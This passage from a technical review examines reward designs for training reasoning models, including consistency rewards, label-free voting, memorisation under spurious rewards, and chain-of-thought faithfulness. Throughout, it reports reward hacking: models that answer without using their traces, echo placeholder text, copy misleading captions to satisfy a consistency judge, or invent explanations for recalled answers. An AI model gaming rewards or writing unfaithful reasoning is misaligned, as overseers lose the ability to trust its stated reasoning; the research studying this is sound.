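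*CORA* also directly tests a plain sum, which adds the rewards before calculating a single advantage. With this method, inconsistency fell to about 1% or less on three of the five benchmarks, but accuracy was lower than with CORA on all five and lower than with no consistency reward on three. This supports the concern behind R1-Reward's formula. Late in training, the answers in a group are often all correct or all wrong, so differences in consistency can dominate the update.

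Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge had a similar effect on a set of questions about spatial relations. Inconsistency was lower than with the small classifier (6.0% versus 7.4%), but so was accuracy (75.3% versus 78.2%). Consistent wrong answers made up 22% of responses, versus 19% with the classifier.

### Keeping the trace and answering again

The model being trained can also serve as the reader. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* proposes ACRE, a method for multiple-choice questions. After the model responds, a program shuffles the answer options and gives the model the same question and trace again. The model writes only a new answer. If the trace determines the choice, the model should pick the same option in its new position.

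The label affects every level of ACRE's reward. Assuming that a correct first answer earns 1, and leaving aside bonuses for format and length, the totals are:

| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

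When the first answer is right, agreement is worth only 0.1. When it is wrong, changing to the right answer earns three times as much as repeating the mistake. ACRE therefore mostly rewards traces from which the model can get the right answer, rather than agreement itself.

The paper measures consistency in two ways. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each trace matched its answer, and the shuffling test measured how often the model kept its choice. The starting model had already learned from worked examples:

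| Model | Judge, MathVista | Judge, MMVU | Shuffling, MMVU | Shuffling, VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 85.2% | 82.3% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
| GRPO with labels | 81.3% | 79.7% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| ACRE | 87.5% | 82.8% | 74.6% | 29.6% |

MathVista contains maths questions with images, and the other two benchmarks contain questions about videos. Training with an outcome reward made the model less consistent according to the judge, and human experts found the same on samples of 50 responses. The shuffling test showed the opposite. So whether outcome rewards reduce agreement depends on how one measures it.

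The shuffling test has a flaw that may explain part of this difference. Many traces end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After the program shuffles the options, C refers to something else, so a model that follows its trace literally will fail the test. On a third video benchmark, the starting model kept its choice only 5.9% of the time, below the 10% expected from picking at random from ten options. This suggests it was often following the letter. Training on the test may partly teach a model to name the content of its choice rather than its letter, which is useful but has little to do with the quality of its reasoning.

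ACRE's accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher than GRPO's across three video benchmarks and 1.5 points higher across two maths benchmarks. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%. The paper also compared reward settings on MMVU, and every other setting it reports scored between 62.9% and 64.5%, so the gain on new questions is probably smaller. The second answer increased training time by 24%.

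Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, remove the end of the trace as well as the answer. In most of their experiments, the program keeps the first 80% of the trace, adds a little noise to the image, and has the model finish the response four times. The reward depends on how many different answers result:

consistency reward = c × (N − |A|) / N

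N is the number of new answers, |A| is the number of different answers among them, and c scales the reward. Four identical answers give a reward of 0.75c, and four different ones give none. The program adds this reward to those for accuracy and format. The consistency term doesn't depend on the label, so wrong answers can receive it in full.

The method assumes that correct reasoning leads to one answer, while flawed reasoning leads to several. Wang, Xu and colleagues confirmed the first part. When they removed the answers from responses with correct reasoning and sampled four new answers for each, they got an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per response. But flawed reasoning can also lead to a single answer. A trace that has already stated "4 × 3 = 12" will probably lead to 12 every time. The algorithm as written also never compares the new answers with the original one. If the contradictory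 pencil response led to 12 in all four continuations, it would earn the full consistency reward, even though its own answer was 15.

The size of the improvement depended on the training algorithm. With RLOO, a relative of GRPO, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 57.8% to 65.5%. With GRPO, it rose only from 63.6% to 64.5%, and with two other algorithms it rose by 1.7 and 2.0 points. The large gain with RLOO partly reflects a poor baseline, since RLOO alone had lowered accuracy on one science benchmark from 73.7% to 53.9%.

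Wang, Xu and colleagues also report more faithful reasoning, but they measured whether the reasoning was correct. They compared the reasoning behind 100 correct answers from each benchmark with published solutions, and the share with flawed reasoning fell from 25.0% to 21.2%. The baseline also appears to be the model before any reinforcement learning, so training with labels alone might have produced the same improvement.

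GRPO-CARE measures agreement without sampling a new answer. Chen, Ge and colleagues keep a second copy of the model and, every ten steps, move its parameters 0.5% of the way towards the current model's. They give this copy the question and the trace, and record the probability it assigns to the response's answer. Only correct responses can earn the bonus, which is half the reward for a correct answer. The response's probability must also be no more than 0.01 below the average for the correct responses in its group.

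The traces in a group all have the same question and correct answer, so differences in probability come from the traces. The program also caps probabilities at 0.95, which removes the incentive to push certainty above that level.

Agreement, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 57.9% with GRPO to 82.4% with GRPO-CARE. Accuracy on the hardest set of video questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. But GRPO-CARE also removes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Removing that penalty without rewarding consistency raised agreement to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%. That is about half of the gain in agreement and about two thirds of the gain in accuracy.

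Chen, Ge and colleagues also tried having the slow copy write a new answer from each trace and giving a bonus if that answer matched the label. This produced the highest agreement of all their methods, 86.4%, but accuracy on the hardest questions was only 49.4%. They attribute the lower accuracy to random variation in the new answers.

### Coherent solutions to a different question

Designers might replace the judge of agreement with a reward model trained to recognise correct solutions, hoping to catch consistent wrong answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested what such models respond to by giving them maths questions with sampled solutions, changing part of the input, and measuring how much their scores changed.

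Deleting the question usually had the smallest effect on the reward models' scores. Pairing a solution with a different question or changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect. Deleting all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer also had a large effect. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and give too little weight to whether it solves the question.

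In another test, a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions. On average across four benchmarks, the chosen solution was correct 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it was not. Without this selection, accuracy was 64.4%. Most of the benefit therefore remained when the reward model judged solutions without the question.

The results do not show that reward models ignore the question. A worked solution often repeats the important facts, so a reader can reconstruct much of the question from it. The larger effect of changed numbers also shows that reward models use the question when it visibly conflicts with the solution. The greater risk is a solution that omits a fact from the question. "Four packs of three, 4 × 3 = 12" uses only numbers from the pencil question and would be correct if there were no free pack. A reward model that relied mainly on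 the solution's coherence would be unlikely to give it a low score.

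## Does leaving out labels prevent memorised answers?

A model can match a label by remembering the answer instead of working it out. This suggests an argument for label-free rewards that has nothing to do with cost:

1. A model can earn an outcome reward by recalling a memorised answer.
2. Training with that reward strengthens recall.
3. A reward computed without the label removes the incentive to recall.
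4. Avoiding recall is worth more than the information about correctness that labels provide.

Experiments mostly support what the argument says about outcome rewards, but not what it says about label-free ones.

### Most designers give other reasons

Few designers of label-free rewards argue that leaving out labels prevents memorised answers. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, cite the cost of human judgements and the small number of fields where a program can check answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes the aim of label-free research as ending dependence on large human-labelled datasets. Lin and colleagues designed CLARity to improve the quality of reasoning.

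The closest statement is in *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025), although they too begin with the cost of labels. RESTRAIN is a variant of voting that gives some weight to every sampled answer and penalises all the responses to a question when no answer is common. After training on about 14,000 maths questions, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 51.0% on six benchmarks, against 51.4% when trained with labels. Training with labels scored higher on all four maths benchmarks, but RESTRAIN scored 80.9% against 73.7% on science and engineering questions from MMLU, and 40.2% against 38.7% on graduate-level science. Yu, Su and colleagues suggest that labels encourage "overfitting to domain-specific patterns".

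This hypothesis is about narrow habits, not memorised answers, and their other results give it little support. When they trained the same model on 5,000 synthetic questions, using another model's answers as labels, it scored higher than with RESTRAIN on both science benchmarks (83.6% against 73.4%, and 43.5% against 40.0%). Plain voting also uses no labels, yet it scored only 59.4% on the MMLU questions in the first experiment, so the absence of labels alone does not explain why RESTRAIN did well there.

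### Training on questions the model has already seen

An outcome reward never shows the model the label. It can only raise the probability of answers the model has already produced, so a memorised answer usually has to come from earlier training data. A correct answer recalled from memory still gets the full reward because, as Wang, Xu and colleagues point out, a reward for accuracy alone is the same whatever the reasoning.

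Suppose two of eight responses to the pencil question recall 15 and make up a derivation, while the other six try to work it out and get 12. The two that recall the answer get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six get −0.58. Recall also weakens the proof by Wen and colleagues that GRPO favours correct traces on average, because a model that has memorised the answer can give it after any trace, sound or flawed.

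Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, tested what happens when reinforcement learning reuses questions from earlier training. To create this overlap, they took about 5,000 questions each from a maths collection called DeepScaleR and a set of medical exam questions, leaving out any that the model already solved more than half the time. They then trained the model to reproduce the final answers, and included explanations in 20% of the examples to keep it from losing its ability to reason. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to the same questions.

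A logit lens converts a model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. When it was applied after reinforcement learning, the final answer already had a high probability in unusually early layers, and this continued throughout the response. The model seemed to have the answer available before it had done much reasoning.

A second test compared two ways of ordering the same response. If K is the negative log-probability that the model gives to a piece of text, the test calculates:

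gap = [K(answer) + K(trace given answer)] − [K(trace) + K(answer given trace)]

A large positive gap means that the response is easier to predict when the trace comes first, which Lin, Zhang and Feng interpret as a sign that the reasoning produced the answer. A gap near zero means that neither order is easier. They measured it only on correct responses:

| Model | Questions used in training | MATH-500 |
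|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.84 | 13.72 |
| After training on answers | 6.08 | 6.92 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.93 | 4.28 |

Most of the fall in the gap happened before reinforcement learning, on both sets of questions, probably because the model had learned to answer without reasoning. Reinforcement learning then reduced the gap by another 5.15 on the training questions and 2.64 on MATH-500. The larger reduction on the training questions is the best evidence in the study that an outcome reward strengthens recall. Lin, Zhang and Feng conclude that the model now worked backwards from the answer on about half of the training questions. An average gap near zero is consistent with that conclusion, but also with a small gap on every question.

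The main comparisons do not include a model that went through reinforcement learning without first training on the answers, so they can't show how much of the change depends on the overlap. MATH-500 is also a poor source of unfamiliar questions, because Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many of them. If that affected the measurement, it probably made the contrast between the two sets look smaller.

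Recalled answers can come with invented explanations. One medical question described a patient with whooping cough, and the model had to choose a medium for growing the bacterium. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chose the right medium but named the wrong bacterium and falsely claimed that laboratories use the medium to isolate that bacterium. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a judge, generally preferred the model's explanations from before reinforcement learning.

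Still, the outcome reward did not teach only recall. It raised accuracy on TheoremQA, a benchmark outside the training data, from 39.6% to 42.4%.

### A remedy that uses the label twice

Lin, Zhang and Feng's remedy, HIPPO, gives the model examples of what it should avoid, which is reasoning as it does when it has the answer in advance. For each question, the model writes eight extra responses with the correct answer in the prompt. A judge with four billion parameters then compares each correct ordinary response with these eight. If the ordinary response wins more than half of the comparisons, it gets a bonus of 0.25, on top of 1 for the correct answer and 1 for the format.

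HIPPO averaged 55.5% accuracy on five maths and general benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On six medical and biology benchmarks, it averaged 55.4%, compared with 53.0%. Its gains over the untrained model are much larger but mean little, because that model's low starting score probably reflects the format of its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 12.1% to 67.2% after the initial training on answers.

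Comparison with a hinted response makes the judge's task easier, because traces written to fit a known answer tend to have several faults at once. When a seven-billion-parameter judge scored traces one at a time, it was right only 53.9% of the time, close to guessing. When it compared traces in pairs, the trace it ranked highest was a good one 86.9% of the time. But such a judge reads only the text, so a recalled answer with a flawless derivation could still receive the bonus.

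HIPPO needs the label to identify correct responses and to write the hints. The experiment that most directly supports the worry about memorised answers therefore addresses it by using labels more rather than removing them.

### Random rewards also raised scores

Experiments with Qwen2.5 models suggest that training can increase recall of memorised answers even when the reward doesn't favour correct answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward that was 1 or 0 at random, and separately with a reward for matching the model's most common wrong answer. Both rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500. The same rewards barely changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy or lowered it.

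Part of Qwen's gain came from learning a format. The experiment used a chat template, a standard layout for conversations, which lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the gain only returned the model to the score it could reach without the template.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included test questions. To check, they gave models only the first 60% of each question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 questions word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. A related Qwen model, given only the start of a question about how many integers satisfy some condition, supplied the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen models,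 Qwen completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

They then wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations, which no model could have memorised. They trained the Qwen model on 700 problems that each took five steps to solve, and in a separate run on 700 ten-step problems. Since the answers were long decimals, the reward measured how close the model came:

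reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here, a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these largely disappeared on ten-step problems. Reversing the reward, so that better answers received lower rewards, quickly ruined the model's performance.

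Wu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a random reward could favour memorised answers because of GRPO's limit on each update. The algorithm stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by about 20%. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random pushes up and down should roughly cancel, but according to this account, without a reachable upper limit, a small upward push remains on tokens that are already likely. On a contaminated question, these include the tokens of the memorised answer.

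### How the training activates recall

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained with such rewards. They focused on questions that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked.

Yan and colleagues found that after training with wrong rewards, Qwen assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 questions but lower probability to the full text, including the question. Llama and OLMo, another open model family, assigned lower probability to both. Yan and colleagues interpret Qwen's result as a sign that the model was learning a shortcut from question to answer at the expense of its general command of language.

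To find the shortcut, the researchers copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the improved accuracy carried over. The results suggested that the shortcut was in layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of these layers, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the leaked MATH-500 questions but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. The original model scored 78% on the same MATH-500 questions, so this removed more than half of the gain. The 78% is surprisingly high for questions chosen because the model got them wrong, which suggests that some of the original errors were due to chance or formatting.

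The same change also lowered accuracy on MinervaMath questions from 88% to 72%. Yan and colleagues count this benchmark as contaminated, but when Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each question, it completed fewer than 1% of them. The layers may therefore do more than retrieve memorised answers.

In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues trained a probe to detect signs of leakage and weakened the relevant neurons only when the probe flagged a question. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had learned to answer correctly, and weakening the neurons made 19 of those answers wrong. It flagged no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. This is good evidence that some of the gain depended on recall, but 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct.

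The pattern seems specific to certain model families. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model showed a weaker version of the same mechanism, and Qwen3-8B also completed partial questions from memory, but Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

### The dispute over contamination

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's existing ability at the task matters, rather than whether it has seen the questions. They measure this ability by how often at least one of several attempts is correct. On the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a logic benchmark, neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the partial questions word for word, but both often found the right answer within a few attempts. Random rewards still helped there, which they should not have done if contamination explained the effect.

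The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on one collection for the maths test and on a set of logic puzzles for the others:

| Test | Signs of leakage | Before training | Random reward | Voting | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8% | 57.5% | 69.4% | 71.0% |
| KOR-Bench, Operation | No | 27.2% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 82.4% |
| KOR-Bench, Counterfactual | No | 17.2% | 30.8% | 16.3% | 79.6% |
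| SynLogic puzzles | No | 1.5% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 42.6% |

Random rewards nearly doubled accuracy on the Operation questions, so a gain from meaningless rewards does not prove contamination. But the alternative explanation has exceptions too. Wu, Wang and colleagues class the Counterfactual questions as another task the models could already do, yet voting slightly lowered Qwen's score on them. Llama's gain on the Operation questions may also have come mostly from better formatting. A random reward raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 69.2%, while a reward for correct formatting alone raised it to 68.8%.

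*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) challenges the explanation based on GRPO's update limit. Random rewards often still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 without the limit, and accuracy sometimes fell with the limit in place. The limit also affected at most 0.2% of tokens, too few to explain a large gain.

Chen, Li and colleagues also found that random rewards helped models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps. Training without the limit then became unstable, and accuracy dropped. They take the gain as evidence against contamination as the explanation, but they also report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed contamination on MATH-500. A better argument for their view is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which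 may also be contaminated, gained much less, so contamination alone is evidently not enough to produce the larger gains.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If n of G responses are correct, true labels would give the correct ones a total reward of n(G − n)/G, measured relative to the group's mean. With random rewards, they lose all of this on average. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if eight responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards therefore push the model, on average, neither towards correct answers nor away from them. The formula may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but it does not explain why they improve.

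These findings are easier to reconcile if training with uninformative rewards reinforces answers and formats that a model was already likely to produce. Those answers may come from memory on contaminated questions and from skill on familiar kinds of problem. The reward contains no information about the label in either case, so leaving out the label does not prevent a model from recalling memorised answers.

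### Labels helped most where recall could not

The same table can be used to check whether avoiding recall is worth the loss of information. Labels beat voting by 1.6 points on MATH-500, where there were signs of leakage, by 26 points on the Operation questions, where there were none, and by almost 40 points on the SynLogic puzzles. If labels helped mainly by teaching recall, their lead should have been smaller on questions that the model had not memorised.

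These tests differ in more than contamination. Qwen was better prepared for maths than for logic puzzles, so its majority answers in maths were probably more reliable. Labels matter more when majority answers are often wrong, but that is also when a designer most needs the reward to contain information about correctness. The experiment with random arithmetic supports the same conclusion, since only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

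None of these experiments tests whether many passes of reinforcement learning over the same labelled questions can make a model memorise new answers. A label-free reward might have an advantage there, but the model could still memorise its own pseudo-labels, including the wrong ones.

### A recalled answer, scored by CoVo and CIR

Some label-free rewards directly favour recall. If a model usually remembers an answer, that answer will tend to win a majority vote. Rewards for certainty have the same problem, because memorised text is easy for the model to predict. A strict check that the answer is consistent with the reasoning neither favours nor penalises recall, because it depends only on the text.

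CoVo scores how early and how steadily the trace favours its final answer, so it can give recall the higher score. The example below applies the published formulas to invented probabilities. Suppose one model saw the pencil question in its earlier training and another did not. Both write the same trace and answer 15. A program records the probability of 15 after the question alone and after each of the first three steps:

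| | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | CoVo's consistency | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Worked-out answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Suppose the only other sampled answer is 12, and the second model gives 12 a higher probability than 15 at the first two points and a lower one at the last two. The worked-out answer is then closest at two of the four points, so its consistency is 0.5. The recalled answer is closest at all four.

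CIR, the measure of causal importance from Yu and colleagues, compares each probability with the one after the full trace, which is 0.95 for both models. Every divergence is zero for the recalled answer. For the worked-out answer, the divergences are 0.495, 0.495, 0.195 and 0 using natural logarithms, and they average about 0.30. The average is 0.43 in base 2, which the earlier CIR examples use. The full formula averages over every token of the trace, but four points are enough to show that the two measures rank the answers in opposite order.

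This can affect training when a model gives both recalled and worked-out answers to the same question. Suppose the first model gets a version of the question with four pencils in each pack, so the label is 20. Four of its responses recall 15 from the original question, and four work out 20. If the probabilities follow the same patterns as before, each response that recalls 15 gets a CoVo reward of 1, and each that works out 20 gets 0.5. Leaving aside the curiosity bonus, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 for 15 and −1 for 20. Rewarding answers that match the label would reverse the signs.

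Neither CoVo nor CIR can distinguish a memorised answer from one that was easy to calculate. A capable model may multiply five by three before it writes anything, which also gives a consistency of 1 and a CIR near zero. The early answers that Lin, Zhang and Feng found could have either cause, but easy calculation is less likely because they chose questions that the model usually got wrong.

With either CoVo or an outcome reward, the model learns only from questions where its sampled answers differ. A memorised answer is therefore a risk only if the model recalls it in some samples but not others.

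### Other ways to prevent or detect recall

New questions address memorisation more directly. The program that writes each random arithmetic problem also calculates its answer, so a designer can have correct labels without paying for human labelling or risking that the model has already seen the questions. This works only in subjects where a program can both create and solve the problems.

Language models can write questions on a wider range of subjects, but these questions don't come with reliable answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) introduces DiagEvo, which, like R-Zero, trains on generated questions and uses the majority answer to each as a pseudo-label. DiagEvo filters the questions by difficulty and by how far the most common answer leads the second most common. This reduces the number of doubtful votes, but a model could still write a question it has seen before, or give the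 same wrong answer most of the time.

Rewording existing questions can make recall less useful. *Learning What to Practice* also describes Self-Harmony, which takes votes on the original question and a variant of it, then chooses the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. Suppose a recalled answer gets 70% of the votes on the original wording and 20% on the variant, while another answer gets 30% and 50%. The recalled answer has the higher ordinary average, 45% to 40%, but the other answer has the higher harmonic mean, 38% to 31%, so Self-Harmony chooses it. The method is meant to make votes more reliable, but it would also penalise an answer that depends on familiar wording.

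Another option is to leave the final answer's tokens out of the update, as OM-GRPO does. This would not directly reinforce a recalled answer, but it would still reinforce the reasoning trace written to justify it.

Developers could also remove questions that were already in the model's training data. Lin, Zhang and Feng consider it impractical to keep the data for each stage of training strictly separate, because the same sources supply several stages. DeepScaleR, for example, includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023, and many other collections reuse the same competitions. They also argue that removing every overlap would discard valuable training material. Giving a model partial questions can identify some overlaps, but it would miss questions that appeared in the training data in different words.

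Testing on questions that were not in a model's training data can show whether an improvement depends on recall, although it does not prevent recall. Wu, Zhang and colleagues recommend using such uncontaminated benchmarks and, where possible, testing several model families. This matters particularly for label-free rewards because many of the gains reported for voting and CoVo come from Qwen models tested on MATH-500. Higher scores on those questions may partly reflect better recall, even though the reward used no labels.

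## Experiments that measured faithfulness after training

Rewarding agreement does not necessarily make a trace faithful, because a trace can agree with an answer it did not help produce. Five studies trained models and then reported some measure of faithfulness. All five used correct labels in at least part of their training. Only one also trained models without any labels, so it is the closest test so far of how a label-free reward affects faithfulness.

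### Outcome rewards can leave the trace unused

Yu and colleagues, who developed CIR and SR, first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an outcome reward alone, separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym. ReasoningGym is a collection of automatically generated puzzles that a program can score, such as rotating a matrix or counting letters. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the model's answers on those tasks.

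A Llama model with three billion parameters stopped reasoning on one number puzzle. The prompt showed the expected format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and the trained model wrote those words as its trace.

To check whether the models needed their traces, Yu and colleagues also trained the same starting model to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model that wrote a trace scored about 5 percentage points lower on average than the one that didn't. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points higher. This comparison uses only accuracy, so it is good independent evidence that low CIR and SR identify tasks where the trace does little to help the model answer correctly.

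Outcome rewards reliably raised both measures only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Both measures also rose on the hardest problems in MATH, with CIR going from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42 as accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. A plausible explanation is that the model could not make such large gains without learning to use its reasoning, while on easier puzzles it could learn to answer without using it.

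Pan and colleagues describe a related pattern in their survey of reward design. In earlier work, faithfulness improved at first under outcome rewards, then levelled off well short of its maximum.

### Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward

Yu and colleagues then added one of their measures to the reward for each response, with equal weight:

reward = outcome + CIR, or reward = outcome + SR

To save computation, they calculated CIR from ten points in the trace instead of every token. GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier for SR.

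Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too. Final accuracy stayed close to what the outcome reward alone achieved. Three more runs with the CIR reward confirmed the accuracy result, although the model learned more slowly at first. The team did not repeat the SR runs because the verifier was too expensive.

The added rewards contain no information about how to solve a task. They did not reliably improve accuracy when the starting model's accuracy was near zero, though they could still encourage more concrete steps. Training on good examples first helped more. On eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 64 traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, then applied the ordinary outcome reward. CIR rose to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the examples, and SR rose to about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. With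 enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

A model could get a high SR by copying the question into its trace. Suppose its trace for the pencil question says only, "The teacher buys four packs of three and gets a fifth pack free. I will find the total." This trace contains no reasoning, but the verifier can work out 15 from it alone. The verifier's reply would probably be the same with or without the question, so SR would be 1.

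The stricter version of the measure, SR−, removes paraphrases of the question before the verifier reads the trace. If a trace only restated the question and added "I will find the total," just that phrase would remain, and the verifier could no longer answer without seeing the question. Models trained with the added rewards still improved on SR−, so copying the question does not explain the whole gain.

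All of these experiments kept the outcome reward. They show that a model can learn to depend more on its trace while labels keep its answers accurate, but not what CIR or SR would do alone. One of the printed traces suggests how a CIR reward might go wrong. After training with it, the model tried to find how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with about twenty arbitrary three-digit numbers each, then gave 557 as the answer, which is more swaps than a string of that length could need.

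That trace probably has a high CIR, because nothing before its last line suggests 557. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.01 at nine of the ten points and 0.99 at the last, CIR is 0.83 in base 2, or 0.57 with natural logarithms. A wrong answer with this trace would receive nearly as much reward as a correct answer that had a high probability from the start, which receives 1. If every answer in a group were wrong, only CIR would separate their rewards, and the update would favour the most surprising one.

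Because SR ignores the model's own answer, it can also reward a trace that contradicts that answer. A model trained with the SR reward added two hexadecimal numbers in its trace and got 0x45befea53, then gave −0xa as its answer.

### A reward for dependence that brought no gain

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, rewarded dependence on the trace in a different kind of task. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and decides whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points. The reward is:

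reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

*Correct* is 1 if the decision matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Dependence* is 1 if the model makes a different decision when a program cuts its trace short. A wrong decision gets no reward, so the bonus cannot reinforce it.

Cutting the untrained model's reasoning trace halfway changed 27.7% of its decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. These changes don't show that the model relies on its reasoning, because disturbing the trace in any way pushes the model towards speaking, whatever the trace contained. With reasoning switched off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

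Mendi and Bent therefore measure dependence on content as the difference between the two figures. Keeping the first half of the real trace preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. They trained three models with each reward and measured the same difference, in percentage points:

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
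| Correct decisions and dependence | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

The runs with the dependence reward averaged about 5.5 points higher, but that gap is no larger than its standard error. Comparing only the third runs would suggest that the reward made things worse. All six trained models also scored below the untrained model's 12.6, so there is no sign that the reward increased dependence on content.

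Mendi and Bent suggest that the reward taught the model to depend on its reasoning in the wrong way. When silence is correct, a model can earn the bonus whenever shortening its reasoning trace makes it speak. Its response then has to depend on the removed span being present, but not necessarily on the words in that span.

Weak training may also have contributed. In the original set-up, about 15 of every 16 groups contained only responses with the same reward, so they provided no training signal for GRPO. A run with more varied responses reduced this to about 3 in 16 without improving the quality of decisions, but the paper does not report its effect on faithfulness. The starting model may also have had limited room to improve. Until at least three quarters of the way through the trace, probes predicted its decision little better than a classifier given only the conversation. At the end they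 predicted it almost perfectly, which suggests that the starting model was already deciding as it reasoned.

The share of traces that gave the correct type of reason for speaking rose from 38% before training to 43% with the accuracy reward and 47% with the dependence reward. This measures whether the stated reason is correct, not whether it influenced the decision, so the increase doesn't show that faithfulness improved. The categories were also hard to apply, and two people who classified the same 120 traces agreed on only 38% of them.

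### Requiring a consistent trace as well as a correct answer

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) rewarded agreement more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, on questions about counting, spatial relations and geometry. With an outcome reward, accuracy rose while the trace and the answer increasingly disagreed. They then gave credit for a correct answer only if a Qwen3 model judged that the trace reached the same conclusion.

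This kept the trace and the answer in agreement. Zhao and colleagues state clearly that they use "faithfulness" to mean this agreement, and that they did not test the model's internal process. The same kind of judge supplied both the reward and the measure. That judge and two other judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of responses, so errors by one judge are unlikely to explain the result.

This reward caused problems when they combined it with training meant to make the model harder to mislead. They added either a caption or the opening of a reasoning trace to 40% of the spatial and counting questions, and each kind of text was correct half the time. With an outcome reward alone, training on these questions made the model better at resisting false captions. When they also required consistency, training became unstable and the model began to copy whatever text it was given.

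In one test, the model had to name the food between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates in a picture. A false caption identified the food as celery sticks. The model trained with both methods repeated the caption as its whole trace and answered "celery sticks", so its trace was fully consistent with its wrong answer. The model trained with added text alone described the picture step by step and correctly answered "carrot sticks".

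Zhao and colleagues suggest that copying came to earn too much reward. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model that always copies the added text is right half the time, and that its trace always matches its answer. It earns an average of 0.5 on those questions under either reward. Suppose also that a model that relies on the image instead is right 60% of the time, and that its trace supports 80% of those correct answers. It earns an average of 0.6 under the outcome reward but only 0.48 when the trace must also agree. The consistency requirement therefore makes copying the better strategy, even though the reward still requires a correct answer.

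### Having other models finish the trace

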